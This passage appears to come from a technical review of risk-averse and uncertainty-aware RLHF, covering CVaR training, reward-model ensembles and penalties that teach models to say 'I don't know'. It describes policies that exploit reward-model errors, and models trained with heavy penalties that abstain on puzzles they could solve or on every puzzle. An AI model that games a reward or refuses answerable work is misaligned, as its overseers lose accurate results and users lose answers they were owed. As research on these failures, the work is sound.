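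Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, gives some evidence of greater movement. On a fixed set of real positive reviews, it was 44.3 after ordinary training and 47.4 after risk-averse training, so the risk-averse model gave each word about 6% less probability on average. The rise was larger at lower values of $\alpha$, with perplexity reaching 48.6 at $\alpha = 0.2$.

### How caution about reward produced lavish praise

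One test opening ended "This movie was awful. The plot was stupid. The acting". The ordinary model continued with a rambling passage that mentioned creepy acting but called the film "still a good movie". The risk-averse model wrote that the acting "was fantastic" and "I would watch this movie over and over again". Another opening described a television film as "the most horrendous, cheap, and BORING television movie ever made". The ordinary model continued with more insults, while the risk-averse model called the film a good comedy with nice casting.

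The reward rises with positivity instead of peaking at a balanced verdict, so effusive praise scores higher than the few conceded strengths a balanced reviewer might offer. The reward also depends on the opening and the continuation together, so faint praise may not offset a scathing opening. Because training aims to avoid low scores, it favors effusive praise, which is the surest way to avoid them in this task.

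Because a reward model gives each text a single score, a policy that always writes the highest-scoring text gets the top score every time, however extreme that text is. Without a KL penalty, this policy therefore maximizes both CVaR and the ordinary average for any single prompt.

With a KL penalty the two can differ, and the direction depends on the reference model. Suppose the objective for one prompt is CVaR minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. For a given cutoff $\eta$, the optimal policy is

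$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\eta - r(x,y))_+}{\alpha\beta}\right).$$

Below the cutoff, this is the ordinary solution with $\alpha\beta$ in place of $\beta$, so risk aversion acts like a weaker KL penalty. Above the cutoff, responses keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. The next table shows this for a scathing, a neutral and a glowing continuation with rewards of −2, 0 and 2, using $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$.

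| Model | Scathing | Neutral | Glowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model that often praises | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After ordinary training | 2% | 12% | 87% |
| After CVaR training | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |
| Reference model that rarely praises | 30% | 69% | 1% |
| After ordinary training | 5% | 86% | 9% |
| After CVaR training | under 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

In the upper half, the best cutoff is 2, and CVaR makes the text more extreme by removing the neutral reviews along with the scathing ones. In the lower half, the best cutoff is 0 because making praise common would increase the KL divergence too much. CVaR then removes only the scathing reviews, and the model praises less often than after ordinary training, so the text becomes more neutral.

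Chaudhary and colleagues' reference model had already been trained on positive reviews, which puts it nearer the upper half. The formula doesn't describe their runs exactly, because their worst samples come from different prompts.

In the toxicity tasks, the same algorithm made the text blander. Prompted with the heading "Crap Article" and the word "This", the ordinary model wrote that the "article is rubbish", while the risk-averse model produced a dull, barely coherent remark about podcasts and the titles of Wikipedia articles. A toxicity classifier gives its best scores to inoffensive text, whether or not it is enthusiastic.

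The researchers selected these few examples and did not measure extremity separately from the reward. The average score on the hardest reviews rose from −1.16 to −0.44, closer to the middle of the scale. This doesn't mean the continuations were neutral, because the hostile openings pull the scores down. The examples show that risk-averse training can produce extreme text, but not how often it does.

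### A model with an adjustable level of risk aversion

Risk-Averse RLHF fixes $\alpha$ before training, so a developer who wants a different value has to train another model. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes $\alpha$ as an input along with the prompt.

They also applied CVaR to each prompt separately, so it covers the worst responses to each one. Suppose a model writes ten continuations of a hostile opening, all scoring about −2, and ten of a friendly one, nine scoring 2 and one scoring −1. If the algorithm pools all twenty, the worst 20% are four continuations of the hostile opening. If it treats the prompts separately, the worst 20% are two continuations of each opening, including the one that scored −1. Liu and colleagues write the Risk-Averse RLHF objective as if it also worked prompt by prompt,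 but Chaudhary and colleagues' algorithm pools the batch.

For each update, the new method draws eight prompts, assigns each an $\alpha$ of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and has the model write 32 responses per prompt. A small additional network predicts the cutoff $\eta$ from the prompt and $\alpha$. Training raises the predicted cutoff if fewer than a fraction $\alpha$ of the responses fall below it, and lowers it if more do.

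Each response then gets the credit

$$u = \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,(\eta - G)_+, \qquad G = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x,\alpha)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

$G$ is a response's reward minus its share of the KL penalty. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and a cutoff of 0.5, responses with $G$ of 0.6 and 0.9 both get a credit of 0.5, while a response with $G$ of 0.3 gets −0.5. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and the same cutoff, the response with $G$ of 0.3 would get 0.28. Apart from a small correction for the KL term, PPO uses these credits in place of the rewards, so the method learns from all 32 responses.

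The model's weights also have to depend on $\alpha$. The researchers froze the original weights and trained five sets of small adjustments to the attention layers, which relate words to each other. A small additional network sets the mix of the five for a given $\alpha$. For Pythia-70M, this adds about 1% to the model's 70 million parameters. Stating $\alpha$ in the prompt was simpler but gave weaker control, even after training.

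The adjustable model nearly matched models trained separately for each level. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a level absent from its training, the adjustable Pythia-70M scored 0.67 on the worst 20% of its film-review continuations, compared with 0.68 for a model trained at that level.

### Does risk aversion narrow the spread of rewards?

For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran Risk-Averse RLHF at several fixed levels. They sampled 64 continuations of each opening and averaged the rewards of the lowest-scoring ones, so "worst 20%" refers to the worst continuations of each opening, not the worst reviews. The reward this time was the classifier's probability that the sentiment is positive.

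| Pythia-70M trained at | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.89 |

The most risk-averse model did better on its worst continuations and worse overall, as the theory predicts. The gap between the first and last columns is 0.13 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.60 for $\alpha = 0.9$. However, the standard deviations over five training runs are about 0.25, larger than the difference of 0.10 in the last column.

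The figures in the bottom row also can't all be correct. If the worst 20% average 0.29 and the worst 80% average 0.89, the continuations in between must average 1.09, but a probability can't exceed 1. The toxicity results for the same level of $\alpha$ imply a similarly impossible value. The table is therefore weak evidence for the size of the effect.

A second experiment avoids this problem by always measuring the worst 20%. As the researchers raised the adjustable model's $\alpha$ from 0.16 to 0.46, its score on film reviews fell from 0.66 to 0.50. On a set of harmful requests, where higher scores mean safer replies, it fell from 8.55 to 6.12. More risk aversion (a lower $\alpha$) therefore seems to raise the lowest rewards.

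Training on the worst replies doesn't always lower the scores of the rest. On the harmful requests, the risk-averse Llama 3.1 8B, trained at $\alpha = 0.1$, also scored higher on the broad measure. It averaged 9.25 on the worst 80% of its replies, compared with 8.86 for the model trained at $\alpha = 0.9$.

The two studies also scored film reviews on different scales, which matters for extremity. Chaudhary and colleagues used the classifier's raw score, while Liu and colleagues converted it to a probability. On a logistic scale, increasing the raw score from 2 to 4 raises the probability only from 88% to 98%. Once a review is clearly positive, more enthusiasm therefore adds almost nothing to the probability, but it keeps increasing the raw score at the same rate.

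### How refusals change with the risk level

Neither study's main results measure hedging. Liu and colleagues also had a language model grade the responses for safety from 0 to 10, but a blunt refusal and a heavily qualified one could get the same grade. The closest evidence on wording is twelve replies from Pythia-2.8B to three harmful requests, with one reply per request at each of four risk levels.

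One user asks how to make poison to kill their boss. All four replies begin with "No". The reply at $\alpha = 0.2$ describes making poison as illegal "for any purpose", advises strongly against it, and suggests finding another job. The reply at $\alpha = 0.8$ still describes the idea as illegal and dangerous, but adds that a licensed professional should supervise any attempt to make a lethal poison. The rewards for the four replies fall steadily from 4.53 to −2.29.

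The other two requests follow the same pattern. When a user wants a mail carrier to hand over a neighbor's packages, the reply at $\alpha = 0.2$ warns about the law, while the reply at $\alpha = 0.8$ suggests legal action against the carrier. When a parent asks how to keep a school to one race, the reply at $\alpha = 0.2$ says this would require discrimination, which it calls unethical. The reply at $\alpha = 0.8$ also calls something illegal and unethical, but then gives a confused account of how schools might teach a particular race.

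Liu and colleagues describe the low-$\alpha$ replies as more conservative, which is true of their content, but their wording is, if anything, more categorical. The words "may", "might", "could" and "probably" appear a total of 3, 5, 1 and 4 times at the four levels from $\alpha = 0.2$ to $\alpha = 0.8$, with no trend toward more hedge words as risk aversion increases. The reward measures harmfulness, and a firm refusal is less harmful than a wavering one.

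Twelve replies are too few to settle the question, and they aren't typical. Even the best of them has a reward of 6.06, which is lower than the 8.61 the same model averaged on the worst 20% of its replies at $\alpha = 0.2$.

### When CVaR would favor "I don't know"

Neither study tested factual questions, where training a model to avoid low rewards is more likely to make it write cautiously. Whether it does depends on which outcomes the training objective pools together.

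Suppose a model can't tell a large group of questions apart, and its answer to each has probability $p$ of being right. As before, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. If CVaR covers the worst fraction $\alpha$ across all these questions, that fraction contains all the wrong answers when they make up less than $\alpha$ of the total. Answering everything then gives

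$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{\alpha - (1+\lambda)(1-p)}{\alpha},$$

which is better than abstaining when

$$p > 1 - \frac{\alpha}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the confidence threshold is 50% for ordinary training, 80% for $\alpha = 0.4$ and 90% for $\alpha = 0.2$. Training at $\alpha = 0.2$ thus has the same effect on this decision as raising the wrong-answer penalty from 1 to 9.

The objective can also take the worst responses to each question separately, as risk-conditioned fine-tuning does. Suppose the model always gives the same answer to a given question. Its responses to that question are then all right or all wrong, so the worst 20% score the same as the rest. Averaging over questions gives $p - \lambda(1-p)$, and the threshold stays at 50% for every $\alpha$. This version penalizes a model for answering inconsistently, but it doesn't make the model more cautious about answers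 that are consistently wrong.

Pooling also has a drawback, because the worst samples in a mixed batch may come mostly from questions the model gets confidently wrong, or from prompts where every response scores badly. An experiment could compare the two versions on questions with known answers and count abstentions and hedges at each level of $\alpha$.

### Risk-aware preference optimization

Direct preference optimization has no separate reward scores to sort. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead applies a risk measure to the model's movement away from the reference model. At each position in a response, the method measures how training has changed the probability of every possible next token. An earlier method averages these changes, which gives a KL divergence. The new method replaces that average with CVaR or another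 risk measure, entropic risk.

Their models generally stayed closer to the reference model while learning to tell preferred responses from rejected ones about as well or better. On AlpacaEval, which tests how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed opponent, their best version won 55.7% of comparisons after adjusting for length, compared with 52.2% for the earlier method and 44.7% for ordinary direct preference optimization.

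"Risk" in this method means drifting from the reference model, not giving a bad answer. Staying close to the reference model preserves its habits, whether those are hedges or flat assertions. The method could therefore slow the loss of hedging if raters dislike doubt, or the spread of caveats if raters like them.

### Rewarding the best outcomes instead

Some developers want the opposite asymmetry. A model that trains on mathematics problems with an ordinary reward often settles on a few familiar approaches, and it then fails repeatedly on problems that need a different one. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the average reward for a prompt with

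$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[e^{\kappa r(x,y)}\big].$$

When $\kappa$ is close to zero, the objective is roughly the average reward. As $\kappa$ grows, the objective approaches the highest reward, so it becomes risk-seeking. A negative $\kappa$ makes it risk-averse.

The change gives rare successes more weight in an update and rare failures less. Suppose a model gets one of 16 attempts right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ordinary training, without rescaling by the standard deviation, gives the right answer a weight of 0.94. Setting $\kappa = 4$ raises that weight to 2.89. If 15 of the 16 are right, the same setting shrinks the weight on the single wrong answer from −0.94 to −0.25.

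Jiang and colleagues first tested this risk-seeking method on an artificial problem with 100 possible actions. The best action earned 1.0, but the policy initially favored one that earned 0.6. Ordinary training stayed at 0.6, while risk-seeking runs with $\kappa$ of 4 or more found the best action. They then trained five language models on mathematics. The method raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was right, and kept or improved single-attempt accuracy.

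*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) goes further and rewards a group of $k$ attempts if at least one is correct. Applying this to a model already trained on single attempts likewise improved its success rate over several attempts without lowering it on single ones.

Rewarding only the best of several attempts can cancel a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a model makes eight independent attempts at a question, each with a 20% chance of being right. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. A single attempt scores −2.2 on average, which is worse than abstaining. But at least one of the eight is right 83% of the time, so the best attempt scores 0.33 on average. This would teach the model to guess at 20% confidence, although with the same penalty on single answers, guessing beats abstaining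 only above 75% confidence.

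## Marking down rewards that are uncertain

CVaR and the reshaping curves treat a reward model's scores as correct and change how much each one counts. A developer can also estimate how wrong a score might be and lower it by more when the likely error is larger. If bold answers have less certain scores than cautious ones, this correction will push a model toward caution even when the reward model gives bold answers higher scores. Researchers have tested such corrections mainly to stop models from exploiting errors in the reward, and have paid much less attention to whether bold answers do have less certain scores.

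### Why reward models disagree

In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, so only the random elements of training differed. The models gave widely varying scores to the same short answer about who created Superman.

Human comparisons cover a tiny part of all possible text. Many scoring functions fit these comparisons about equally well but can differ a lot on text unlike the training examples. Fine-tuning makes the problem worse because it pushes the policy toward high-scoring text, including text that scores high only by mistake.

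Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much such models can differ. They pretrained five copies of a small language model from different random starting points and turned each copy into five reward models, giving 25 per task. On ordinary test comparisons, the standard deviation of the 25 models' accuracy was below one percentage point. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as PPO moved the policy away from its starting point.

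Reward models that score the same text form an ensemble, and disagreement among them gives some warning of error. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), five models predicted preferences for 37,614 pairs of responses, and a synthetic judge determined whether the ensemble was right. The variance of the models' predicted probabilities averaged 0.0100 on pairs the ensemble got wrong and 0.0057 on pairs it got right. These variances correspond to standard deviations of about 10 and 7.5 percentage points, so disagreement is informative but far from reliable for detecting errors.

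The arbitrary zero point of reward scores also causes a problem when taking the minimum across several models. If one model's scores for a prompt are all three points lower than the others', its score will nearly always be the minimum, however it ranks the responses. Eisenstein and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

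### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine an ensemble's scores into one reward. The table applies each method to two answers. Five reward models score the first answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all five score the second answer 1.

| Rule | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
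| Mean | 2 | 1 |
| Minimum | −2 | 1 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0 | 1 |

The mean favors the first answer, and the other two rules favor the second. Averaging reduces a single model's error without removing it, so a policy can still earn a higher reward for text that one model greatly overrates. The minimum protects against this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the text, but it ignores the other four scores. The variance penalty uses all five scores, but the developer must choose its coefficient, which is 0.5 here.

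Training and running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) therefore builds the ensemble from small sets of added weights. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) uses one model that outputs a mean and a spread for each response. Both methods subtract a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from the reward.

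### Deriving a penalty from an adversary

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They replace a response's single score with a probability distribution $p(r)$ over its possible rewards. An imaginary adversary then picks another distribution $Q$ to make the average reward as low as possible, but pays for moving away from $p$:

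$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

This is the fine-tuning problem turned upside down, and the same substitution solves it. The adversary's best choice is $Q^*(r) \propto p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts probability toward low rewards. The expression in braces equals

$$-\beta\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*),$$

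and its second term is zero when $Q = Q^*$. The marked-down reward is therefore

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

which is called the entropic risk measure. It never exceeds the average reward, and it equals the average only when the reward is certain.

RVPO combines scores on different criteria with the same formula, using $1/\beta$ as its risk coefficient, so the limits are the same. When $\beta$ is very large, distortion costs too much to be worthwhile, and the formula gives the mean. When $\beta$ is close to zero, distortion is nearly free, and the formula gives the minimum. If the reward has a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}] = e^{-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, and

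$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is the variance penalty with a coefficient of $1/(2\beta)$.

The Gaussian formula can be very inaccurate at small values of $\beta$ when the scores are far from normally distributed. The next table uses the first answer from the example, whose scores have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4.

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
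| 10 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −2.00 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −18.00 |

In the last row, the Gaussian formula gives a reward 16 points below the lowest score from any of the five models. Hahami and colleagues point this out but still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance, such as how lopsided the distribution is. But the variance is also hard to estimate with five models, and its typical relative error is about 71%.

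### A bold answer and a cautious one

Suppose a bold answer has a mean reward of 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a cautious answer has a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The table gives their marked-down rewards under the Gaussian formula, and how often the optimal policy gives the cautious answer if the reference model gives both equally often.

| $\beta$ | Bold answer | Cautious answer | Cautious share, mean rewards | Cautious share, marked-down rewards |
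|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.91 | 12% | 91% |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.98 | 38% | 44% |

The cautious answer has the higher marked-down reward when $\beta$ is below 1.08. In general, it does when the difference in variance, divided by $2\beta$, exceeds the difference in means. Weakening the KL penalty therefore makes this policy more cautious, whereas it makes the policy bolder when the rewards are means.

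That happens because one coefficient sets both the penalty for leaving the reference model and the penalty for distorting the reward. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity and say that they need not be. In practice they differ greatly. Coste and colleagues report one PPO run with a variance coefficient of 0.1. Their main PPO experiments used a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula would give a variance coefficient of 50.

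The formula also has an optimistic counterpart, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which equals $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$ for a normal distribution. At $\beta = 0.5$, the bold answer scores 4.25 and the cautious one 1.09. To derive it, Hahami and colleagues shift rewards so that the highest is zero, then treat $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response with reward $r$ succeeds. Averaging that probability over the possible rewards gives the formula. This optimistic formula has the same form as the risk-seeking objective that Jiang and colleagues used for mathematics, but it averages over the possible scores of one response instead of the scores of many responses.

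Optimism makes sense when the developer can learn from trying an uncertain response, for instance because raters will judge it and the reward model will be trained on their judgments. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* contrasts this case with training on a fixed set of comparisons, where nobody will correct the reward model's errors that the policy finds. If the distribution $p$ is accurate and the aim is just the highest average reward, the mean is the right score and needs neither correction. The argument for pessimism is that training steers the policy toward overrated text, so the scores of its outputs tend to be too high.

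### What the corrections achieved in training

To test the three rules, Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the "true" reward. They trained an ensemble of five small reward models, with 44 million parameters each, on its judgments. In one version of the experiment, they also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy then generated up to 12,500 responses per prompt, and the ensemble picked the best.

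Using an ensemble improved the final result, as measured by the large reward model, by about 30% over using a single small model, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, choosing responses by the ensemble's mean score eventually gave worse responses as the number of samples grew, but choosing by the minimum score or with a variance penalty did not.

Keeping the true reward from falling during training was harder with PPO. The minimum and the variance penalty both needed a small KL penalty of 0.01, while a single reward model needed one of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when PPO trained on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. The variance penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward models agree.

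Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons and found less difference between the rules, though the mean usually performed best or close to it. How much the reward models differed from each other mattered more. In a test on summaries, responses chosen by five separately pretrained models beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a single model.

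Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply each response's KL penalty by the variance of its score instead of changing the reward. The policy then changes the probability of a response less when its score is uncertain. They fine-tuned GPT-2 80 times with ordinary PPO and 80 times with this method, using ten reward models, and judged the results with a larger one. Of the ordinary policies, 29% did worse than the reference model, compared with 5% of the variance-aware ones. The average rewards, 0.31 and 0.34, were statistically indistinguishable, so the benefit was fewer bad runs.

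In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, the same researchers subtracted a baseline for the prompt from each score and divided the result by the variance. They compared this method with ordinary PPO and with a variance penalty with a coefficient of 0.1. The table gives the probability of doing worse than the reference model, ordered from the tightest limit on the policy's movement to the loosest.

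| Method | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 16% to 38% | 28% to 64% |
| Variance penalty | 16% to 37% | 27% to 62% |
| Division by variance | 15% to 25% | 7% to 5% |

The variance penalty made almost no difference. A larger coefficient might have had more effect, but in Banerjee and colleagues' simulated problems with 100 possible responses, raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased the probability of doing worse from 20% to 33%. This is a reason to be wary of the very large coefficients that the Gaussian formula gives when $\beta$ is small.

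Division by variance treats the bold and cautious answers differently from subtraction. The baseline is an average of a prompt's scores, weighted toward the more certain ones. If the bold and cautious answers are the only candidates, the baseline is 1.04, slightly above the cautious answer's mean. The bold answer then wins, with a new score of 0.43 against −0.43 for the cautious one. Adding a poor answer with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 lowers the baseline to 0.53, and the cautious answer then wins with 5.2 against 0.65. The method favors answers that are reliably better than the alternatives, whether or not they are cautious.

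Other methods reduce the influence of uncertain scores, whether they are high or low. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reweights GRPO updates according to uncertainty, and reports less exploitation of reward errors on three preference datasets. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gives more weight to AI judges that are confident in their ratings, and drops cases where the judges disagree. If bold answers had very uncertain scores, subtracting the variance would make them rarer, while ignoring those scores would leave them about as common as in the reference model.

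### Errors that every reward model shares

None of these corrections helps when all the reward models make the same mistake, because then there is little disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such cases. In the data for training a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses contained lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses contained them. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality.

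*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this failure. As an ensemble grows, independent errors average out, but the policy converges on whatever is optimal for the reward models' shared bias. The bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues measured could be a shared one, since hedging a right answer lowered accuracy for all five of their reward models. Adding more reward models with the same bias would not correct it.

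One of the shared errors produced blander text. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries for agreeing with the source document, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary with few details has little that could contradict the source, and the reward models all scored such summaries highly. A penalty on uncertainty might have a similar effect, but the ensemble in that test used the plain mean of its members' scores, and individual members had the same effect on their own.

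### Ignorance and disagreement

Suppose raters split evenly between a blunt answer and a neutral one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two answers should get equal scores. With enough data, every reward model in an ensemble will learn this, so the ensemble will show no uncertainty about the difference in scores, even though the raters are as divided as they can be. *RewardUQ* (2026) states the underlying assumption that the preference probability accounts for all the randomness in people's choices. Uncertainty in the scores then reflects only what the reward model has not learned, which more data can reduce.

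A developer who wants to mark down answers that divide people needs a reward model that predicts the division. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Raters had conflicting preferences on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most conflicts came from differences in taste or ambiguous prompts, and few came from mistakes. Standard reward models still predicted about as strong a preference on these pairs as on pairs where raters agreed.

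The researchers then used the individual ratings to train a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response. Given one pair that divided raters and one they agreed on, the model identified the divided pair 62% of the time on one dataset and 58% on the other. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models were right 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Disagreement is predictable to some extent, but a penalty based on these predictions would often mark down the wrong answers.

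*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) estimates disagreement among raters from the spread of scores that each model predicts, and ignorance from the differences between models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward for both kinds of uncertainty, which cut exploitation of the reward by 93.6% in simple grid worlds. The 2026 paper reports no results for language models, so it offers no evidence about their wording.

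Some of the results for variance-aware PPO also concern disagreement. In its experiments with larger policies, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* asked a language model to imitate a diverse population and give each text a range of scores, wider if people were likely to disagree. For Mistral-7B, the share of policies that did worse than the reference model fell from 36% to 7% with one such judge, but only from 48% to 41% with another. Because the middle of the range served as the true reward, these runs test how the method handles predicted disagreement and can't show whether it protects against a judge that is wrong.

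### Do bold answers have more uncertain scores?

Marking down rewards for either ignorance or disagreement would favor bland text if bold answers had the higher variance. None of these studies compares the variance of bold and cautious answers to the same question. The closest measurements are of responses grouped by topic. Banerjee and colleagues had their ten reward models score pairs of responses in four categories, on a scale from 1 to 20.

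| Type of prompt | Variance of the better answer's score | Variance of the gap between the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Difficult chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

The last column is more useful because the gap between the two answers' scores excludes any constant that a reward model adds to all its scores for a prompt. The reward models agreed almost perfectly about reasoning, where answers are usually definite, and least about ordinary chat. This is some evidence against a simple link between definite claims and uncertain scores. But the gap also varies less when the two answers are similar, as a correct solution and one with a small error often are.

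How rare a kind of text is in the preference data may predict the uncertainty of its reward better than how bold it is. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, argue that rewards are less certain for behavior that people have seldom compared. Their example is a policy that takes many different routes through a maze, so that each route gets few comparisons. By the same reasoning, an eccentric opinion should have a less certain score than a conventional one. But hedged text may be rarer than plain claims. In the comparison data that Zhou and colleagues examined, only about 5% of texts contained an expression of doubt. A penalty for uncertain rewards could therefore lower the score of "I'm not sure" more than that of a plain claim.

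Cautious replies can divide raters as well. *Diverging Preferences* gives the example of a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Raters disagreed about whether a long list of factors was better than a short reply that it depends on personal preference. In one of the paper's two datasets, 20% of the classified conflicts involved two different ways of refusing a request. This figure describes what the conflicts were about, so it doesn't show whether cautious replies divide raters more often than bold ones. The pattern may be different for political questions, where raters disagree about the position itself.

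The plain and hedged answers that Fein and colleagues wrote would allow a direct test. A researcher could train ten reward models on the same comparisons, score both versions of each answer relative to a fixed benchmark reply, and compare the variances of the scores. If the hedged versions' scores varied more, subtracting the variance from the reward would tend to make a model blunter.

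## Penalising wrong answers, and whether models then say "I don't know"

When a program checks the answers, a developer can discourage risky claims without estimating how uncertain their reward is. In theory, deducting $\lambda$ points for each error is enough, because the model then scores best by saying "I don't know" whenever its chance of being right is below $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Experiments mostly confirm this when the penalty applies during training, although a heavy penalty sometimes stops a model from answering altogether. Stating the penalty in the prompt works much less well.

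Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2026 *Nature* article that most tests reward guessing because they don't penalize errors. In an example of such guessing from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a widely used chatbot confidently gave three different titles for Kalai's PhD dissertation, all wrong. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four common benchmarks and finds that none gives credit for abstaining.

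### Reinforced Hesitation on logic puzzles

Mohamadi and colleagues use the penalty in training and call the method Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-\lambda$. Their main test used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model reads what five to seven inhabitants say and must work out who is which. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 puzzles, about a third of them hard, and repeated the training with six values of $\lambda$. The prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it wasn't confident.

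Without a penalty, the model answered almost every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With penalties from 1 to 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. A penalty of 10 brought errors below 1%. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle. A caption in the paper's appendix conflicts with these figures, giving almost no abstention for penalties up to 5. But the paper's other results, including an overall abstention rate of 19.5% at a penalty of 1, support the main text.

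The model was more likely to abstain on questions it would have got wrong. Of the answers it gave, 84% were right without a penalty, 95% with a penalty of 1 and over 99% with a penalty of 10. If it had abstained at random, that share would have stayed at 84%.

The model trained with a penalty of 1 could correctly answer many of the questions it had abstained on if it was asked again. When the researchers asked each question up to 64 times and kept the first response that wasn't an abstention, abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and the remainder, mostly errors, rose from 3% to 7%. The extra answers were therefore right about 79% of the time, well above the 50% at which answering becomes worthwhile.

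The researchers also read 44 abstentions. In 59% of them, the model blamed time or effort, with phrases like "This is taking too long", and in 23% it called the puzzle too hard. The prompt may have encouraged such excuses, because it included an instruction to abstain if the model couldn't reach a clear answer within 4,000 tokens.

Some of the caution at a penalty of 10, where the threshold for answering is 91%, was excessive. The paper lists five puzzles that the model trained with this penalty was especially reluctant to answer. The model trained without a penalty solved two of them about 87% of the time, so abstaining on those was consistent with the threshold. It solved the other three at least 98% of the time, yet the penalised model abstained in 69% to 78% of its attempts.

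### Why abstention can surge or take over

With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around the 80th training step, then fell to about 10% by the 300th. It stayed above 95% on hard puzzles. Mohamadi and colleagues see the fall on easy puzzles as evidence that the model was learning when to answer and had not lost the ability to solve puzzles.

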